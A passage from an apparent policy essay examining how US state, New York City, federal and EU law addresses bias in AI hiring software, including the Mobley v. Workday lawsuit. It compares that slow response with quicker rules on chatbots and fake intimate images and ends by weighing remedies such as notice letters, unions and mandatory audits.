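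The act also has large exemptions. Outside their own hiring, most health-care providers and insurers have separate, lighter duties, and the act does not cover technologies used to prevent fraud. A Colorado version of Rotterdam's welfare scores might therefore be exempt.

But the letters could be very useful to lawyers. Rejected applicants can still sue for discrimination, and a letter naming the software would prove that it played a part in the decision. The act also makes developers liable for their share of the fault, and voids contracts that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

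### New York City's audits

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' pass rates, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 can publish the figure and keep using the tool.

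For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is ignoring the law, has decided that it is exempt, or doesn't use such software at all.

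The city has done little to find out which it is. The state comptroller audited its enforcement for the two years to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that when the auditors called its complaint line twelve times, only three calls reached the right place.

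The two complaints probably understate how much New Yorkers object to hiring software. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, especially where the employer hasn't posted an audit. Employers that fail to post one are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. The city has agreed to do more reviews without waiting for complaints, which is the recommendation in the comptroller's audit most likely to help.

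### California, Illinois and Europe

Illinois's law has the strongest wording of the American laws described here. Its rules on AI in employment have been in force since January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. They forbid employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever the intention, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Workers can bring complaints under the state's ordinary civil rights law. Less than a year is too short to judge how well the rules work.

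California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination law covers automated hiring and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The state's new privacy rules start on the same day as Colorado's act, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's privacy rules apply only to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only where software substantially replaces a human decision. They don't cover an employer if someone who understands the software's output reviews it along with other information and has the authority to change the result.

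That exemption depends heavily on the reviewer, but participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment mostly followed a biased AI even though they were free to ignore it. A company covered by California's rules must let people opt out of the software or appeal to a human. But this duty doesn't apply to a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, as long as it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, which applicants can't check.

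The European Union has the most ambitious rules. Its AI Act classifies systems used in employment, education and credit as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep records. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

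The same regulation could also help organisations detect bias. To compare pass rates, an employer needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law normally restricts. The AI Act already let makers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI. It does not require them to check for bias, however, and most organisations cannot be required to do so until December 2027.

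### The federal retreat

Most legal claims about biased software depend on *disparate impact*, the principle that an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, unless the practice serves a real business need. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using this principle. The administration's reason was that it pushed employers towards racial balancing to avoid lawsuits, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The EEOC had earlier backed the applicant in the Workday case and cited its own guidance on bias in hiring software. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

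The order binds agencies, not courts, so people can still sue under the statutes. But an agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has proved anything, and a rejected applicant can't. Losing agency enforcement therefore hurts victims most when they know little about what happened to them.

The administration also issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and singled out Colorado's. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* lists this order among the pressures on the old Colorado law, along with the lawsuit against it and the attorney general's decision not to enforce it. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit gives a legislature one more reason to write a weaker one. New York and New Jersey, by contrast, have recently strengthened their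 rules on disparate impact.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which made him suspect that no person had read the application. He sued Workday in 2023.

An applicant like Mobley would normally have to sue each employer separately, with one rejection as evidence each time. His lawyers argued instead that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because employers hand over part of their hiring decisions to its software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found this plausible enough to let the case proceed, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. If courts accept this argument, applicants can challenge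 a pattern of rejections across hundreds of employers in one lawsuit. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a collective claim of age discrimination.

Workday has since lost several rulings. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's civil rights law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, this law can make Workday liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable, and applicants from other states can sue because the company allegedly runs the tools from California. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That ruling could still be overturned, since two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, according to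 HR Dive.

The plaintiffs have had much less success getting evidence. Workday tests its software for bias, but in May a magistrate judge ruled that the results are confidential because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' records on applicants, because Workday has no right to demand them from the customers, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put their bias testing under their lawyers' direction too. That is sound advice for a company, but if it becomes common practice, the companies with the best evidence of hidden bias will have a legal right to withhold it.

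On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective claim and reject wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's argument. People belong to the collective only if Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that this happened to the great majority of the 15,000. Employers choose whether to switch the features on. Of the employers the plaintiffs describe, 112 had switched them on and nearly 500 hadn't, and applicants reported the same rejection or silence from both groups.

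Workday offers this last point as a defence, and it could be a good one, since it may mean the software made little difference. But the rejections would look the same if the software did discriminate. Workday says the data that could settle the matter doesn't include applicants' ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has yet considered whether the software is biased.

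### People who object when asked

People can disapprove of uses of AI that they rarely think about. Gallup found this when it asked about hiring, and Pew Research Center found in late 2022 that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. When Pew later asked directly about bias in decisions made by AI, 55% said they were highly concerned, according to its April 2025 report.

But in the 2022 survey, 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. So many of those who reject hiring software must have an objection other than unequal treatment, perhaps that it can't see a person's potential or that a human being ought to decide. A politician responding to them might require a manager to approve each rejection, which would satisfy the complaint but leave any bias in the software unchanged.

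There is little sign that these opinions lead to action. In the exit polls after the November midterms, voters could name data centres as an influence on their vote, but apparently not hiring software. Hiring software has no equivalent of the petitions in Ohio. New York's two complaints are about the only direct count of people who objected, and that count is too low by an unknown amount because of the broken telephone line.

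On the evidence from hiring, all three conditions hold. The second is the least certain, because the Colorado, California and Illinois laws are either new or haven't taken effect, and any of them could turn out stronger in practice than their wording suggests.

### Faster laws on chatbots and fake images

Legislators can act quickly on AI when they want to. Several governments have dealt with discrimination and a more visible harm at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison of their responses to each.

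| Government | Discrimination in decisions | Chatbots or fake intimate images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, spring 2025 | The president told agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules | Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent |
| California, October 2025 | The governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act | The governor signed a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue |
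| Colorado, 2026 | The legislature replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with notice and review | The legislature passed a chatbot safety act |
| European Union, July 2026 | Legislators delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months | Legislators banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent |

Europe is the clearest case because a single regulation set the dates for both the ban on fake intimate images and the rules on hiring. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, little more than four months after the regulation was published. The hiring rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

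The table gives selected examples and leaves out California's civil rights regulations, which took effect in the same month as the veto. Some harms are also harder to legislate against than others. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody should make sexual images of a stranger, but fair hiring tests involve disputes about statistics, cost and what counts as a qualification. Still, broader legislation follows a similar pattern. By the end of 2025 nearly every American state had a law against sexual deepfakes, but no state that year passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination as strong as Colorado's original. Virginia's governor vetoed a broad bill, and Texas passed a law that applies only to intentional discrimination.

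Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, best show how quickly regulators and companies can respond. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Other parents also sued, and some testified before Congress. Within about thirteen months of Garcia's lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children, California had passed its law, and Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. By comparison, the press reported on Amazon's biased recruiting tool in 2018, and eight years later no American law requires an employer outside New York City to publish a bias audit.

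Whether a harm gets a response may depend less on whether people see it happening than on whether it leaves a record that connects it to a particular person. The chatbot conversations were private, and the parents mostly had no idea what was in them. They found out afterwards from the transcripts, which a senator or a jury could also read. A rejected applicant has no transcript, and if she had one, it would show only a score.

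### Insurance, monitoring and prices

If that is right, law and public pressure should reach some other low-visibility harms better than they reach hiring bias. Health insurance is a good example, because patients know when an insurer has refused to pay. Several lawsuits accuse American insurers of letting algorithms decide such refusals, which the insurers deny. The harm is fairly well documented, anger about refusals is widespread, and since 2025 California has required a doctor or another qualified clinician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. But few patients use the remedies they have. According to the health research organisation KFF, people appealed about 12% of private Medicare insurers' refusals of treatment requests in 2023, and won at least partly in about 82% of those appeals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved. A right to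 human review, like the one in Colorado's act, will therefore probably help the people who use it but leave most of the harm in place.

Workers under electronic monitoring are in a better position than job applicants because they share a workplace, where they can compare warnings, work out what the software measures and complain together. Legal remedies are patchy. New York State requires employers to give notice of electronic monitoring but doesn't limit it. European Union countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules requiring that a human, not software, decide whether to dismiss people who get their work through apps. Workers can see this harm, but it looks under-addressed in much of the United States.

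Individualised pricing is closer to hiring, since a shopper sees only her own price, but it has been easier to expose. In 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers add the same groceries to their Instacart baskets at the same time, and found that some people's prices for an item were up to 23% higher than others'. Instacart said it was running random price tests that didn't use personal data, but it ended the tests within weeks. New York now requires shops to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Job applicants can't easily make the same comparison, because no two of them have the same CV.

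Efforts to restrict police surveillance have had less success. In 2026, Colorado legislators considered three bills to limit police access to data that could identify people, including records of where cars had been, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. They shelved all three in the same session in which they passed the chatbot act.

### Whether the backlash helps or gets in the way

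The timing of these measures doesn't fit Furze's fear that nobody would act on hidden harms once the public stopped being angry. New York's city council passed its audit law in 2021, and the European Commission put hiring and credit on its high-risk list the same year, before ChatGPT existed. Colorado and Illinois passed their laws in 2024. Legislators weakened or delayed two of these four measures in 2026, when dislike of AI was at or near its peak.

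Officials attributed the European delay to late standards, and Colorado's retreat to a lawsuit, opposition from business and pressure from Washington. These would have existed even if nobody had ever complained about chatbots. The backlash might still do harm by using up attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect on what individuals worry about, but legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff. Colorado's department of law is writing rules for chatbots and for automated decisions together, with two days a week of new staff time budgeted for the rules on automated decisions.

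Some evidence suggests that the backlash helps. The Swiss surveys suggest that the mood about generative AI made people less willing to accept automated decisions about loans and jobs. Not every law passed during the backlash is weak, either. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Many of the governors elected in November also promised stricter rules for data centres, and politicians who have fought the industry once may find it easier to do so again, though that is only a guess.

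Public anger seems to have had little to do with creating or weakening these laws. Specialists, civil rights groups and a few legislators wrote them, and business groups with lawyers got some of them weakened. Ordinary voters hardly took part. If public anger did matter so little, the backlash could fade without much loss to the victims of biased software.

### What can work without mass protest

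Sometimes a legal remedy needs only one person to discover the harm. In 2020 the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman's application, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with the same details but a more recent date of birth. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company's software had automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women over 55 or men over 60. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. Her test worked because the rule was absolute. A pair of applications would usually prove nothing if the software merely lowered women's chances of an interview from 20% to 14%.

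Notice can also lead to a lawsuit. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a housing voucher, learned in 2021 that a landlord had turned her down because of a tenant-screening service, SafeRent. If the landlord had given no reason, she would not have known to sue the company. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, but in a 2024 settlement it agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the scores. Her case is the best argument for Colorado's letters, even if most people throw them away.

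Unions can bargain for more than individuals can, including the right to see how software rates their members. They can then compare results across hundreds of people, much as the Instacart volunteers did. The actors' agreement on AI replicas shows that unions can win such terms. But unions represent people who already have the job, and a rejected applicant has no union or colleagues to compare results with. In hiring, bargaining therefore helps mainly with promotions and transfers.

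Audits are the only one of these remedies that can find all 60 women in the example, or at least establish how many there are. Judging by New York's experience, the law has to say which tools it covers, so that employers don't decide this themselves, and officials have to check employers without waiting for complaints. The audit should cover each job separately, because combined figures can hide bias, as pymetrics's did. Employers should also have to send the results to a regulator, which would make it harder to keep them in a lawyer's files. None of this requires public anger or even public awareness, but somebody has to pay for the inspectors.
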